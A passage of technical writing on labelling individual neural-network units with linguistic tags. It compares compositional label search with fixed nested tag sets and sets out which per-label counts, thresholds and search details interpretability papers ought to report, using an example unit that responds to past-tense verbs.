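Searching is better for describing an individual unit, but the tag set still influences the result. In their response to reviewers, which NeurIPS published with the paper, Mu and Andreas agree that the choice of basic labels strongly influences what a search finds. For example, a search over Penn tags can build Tense=Past, but it can't build "plural noun for an animal" unless the basic labels include one for animals.

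A fixed tag set with at least two nested levels is better for comparing layers, models or dictionaries. The search is worth the effort when the goal is to explain what one unit does, or to decide which unit to alter to change a model's tenses. A researcher can also combine the two by searching on one model, putting the labels that recur into a short list, and using that list unchanged on other models.

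### What to report

If a paper reports counts for the finest labels, readers can work out how a unit would score at another level of detail, which they can't do from the F1 for one label. For unit V, five pairs of counts are enough to calculate precision, recall, F1, IoU and mutual information for VBD, Tense=Past or VERB: 30 of 35 VBD, 18 of 25 VBN, 0 of 50 other verbs, 2 of 70 adjectives, and 0 of 820 other tokens. Comparing finite verbs with participles takes separate counts for the remaining verb tags, so it is best to publish counts for the most detailed labels available.

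For graded activations, the token count, mean and variance under each fine label are enough to recalculate correlations and variance shares after any merge. Recalculating AUC requires more data, such as a histogram of activations for each label, or the activations themselves with an index to the tokens.

Readers also need the activation threshold, the rule for matching words to tokens, and the name and release of the treebank, since labels change between releases. If the label came from a search, the paper should give the full list of basic labels, the maximum length of a formula, and the scores of the next-best labels. For unit V, a reader who sees 0.87 for Tense=Past beside 0.71 for VBD and 0.60 for VERB can judge how clear the choice was.
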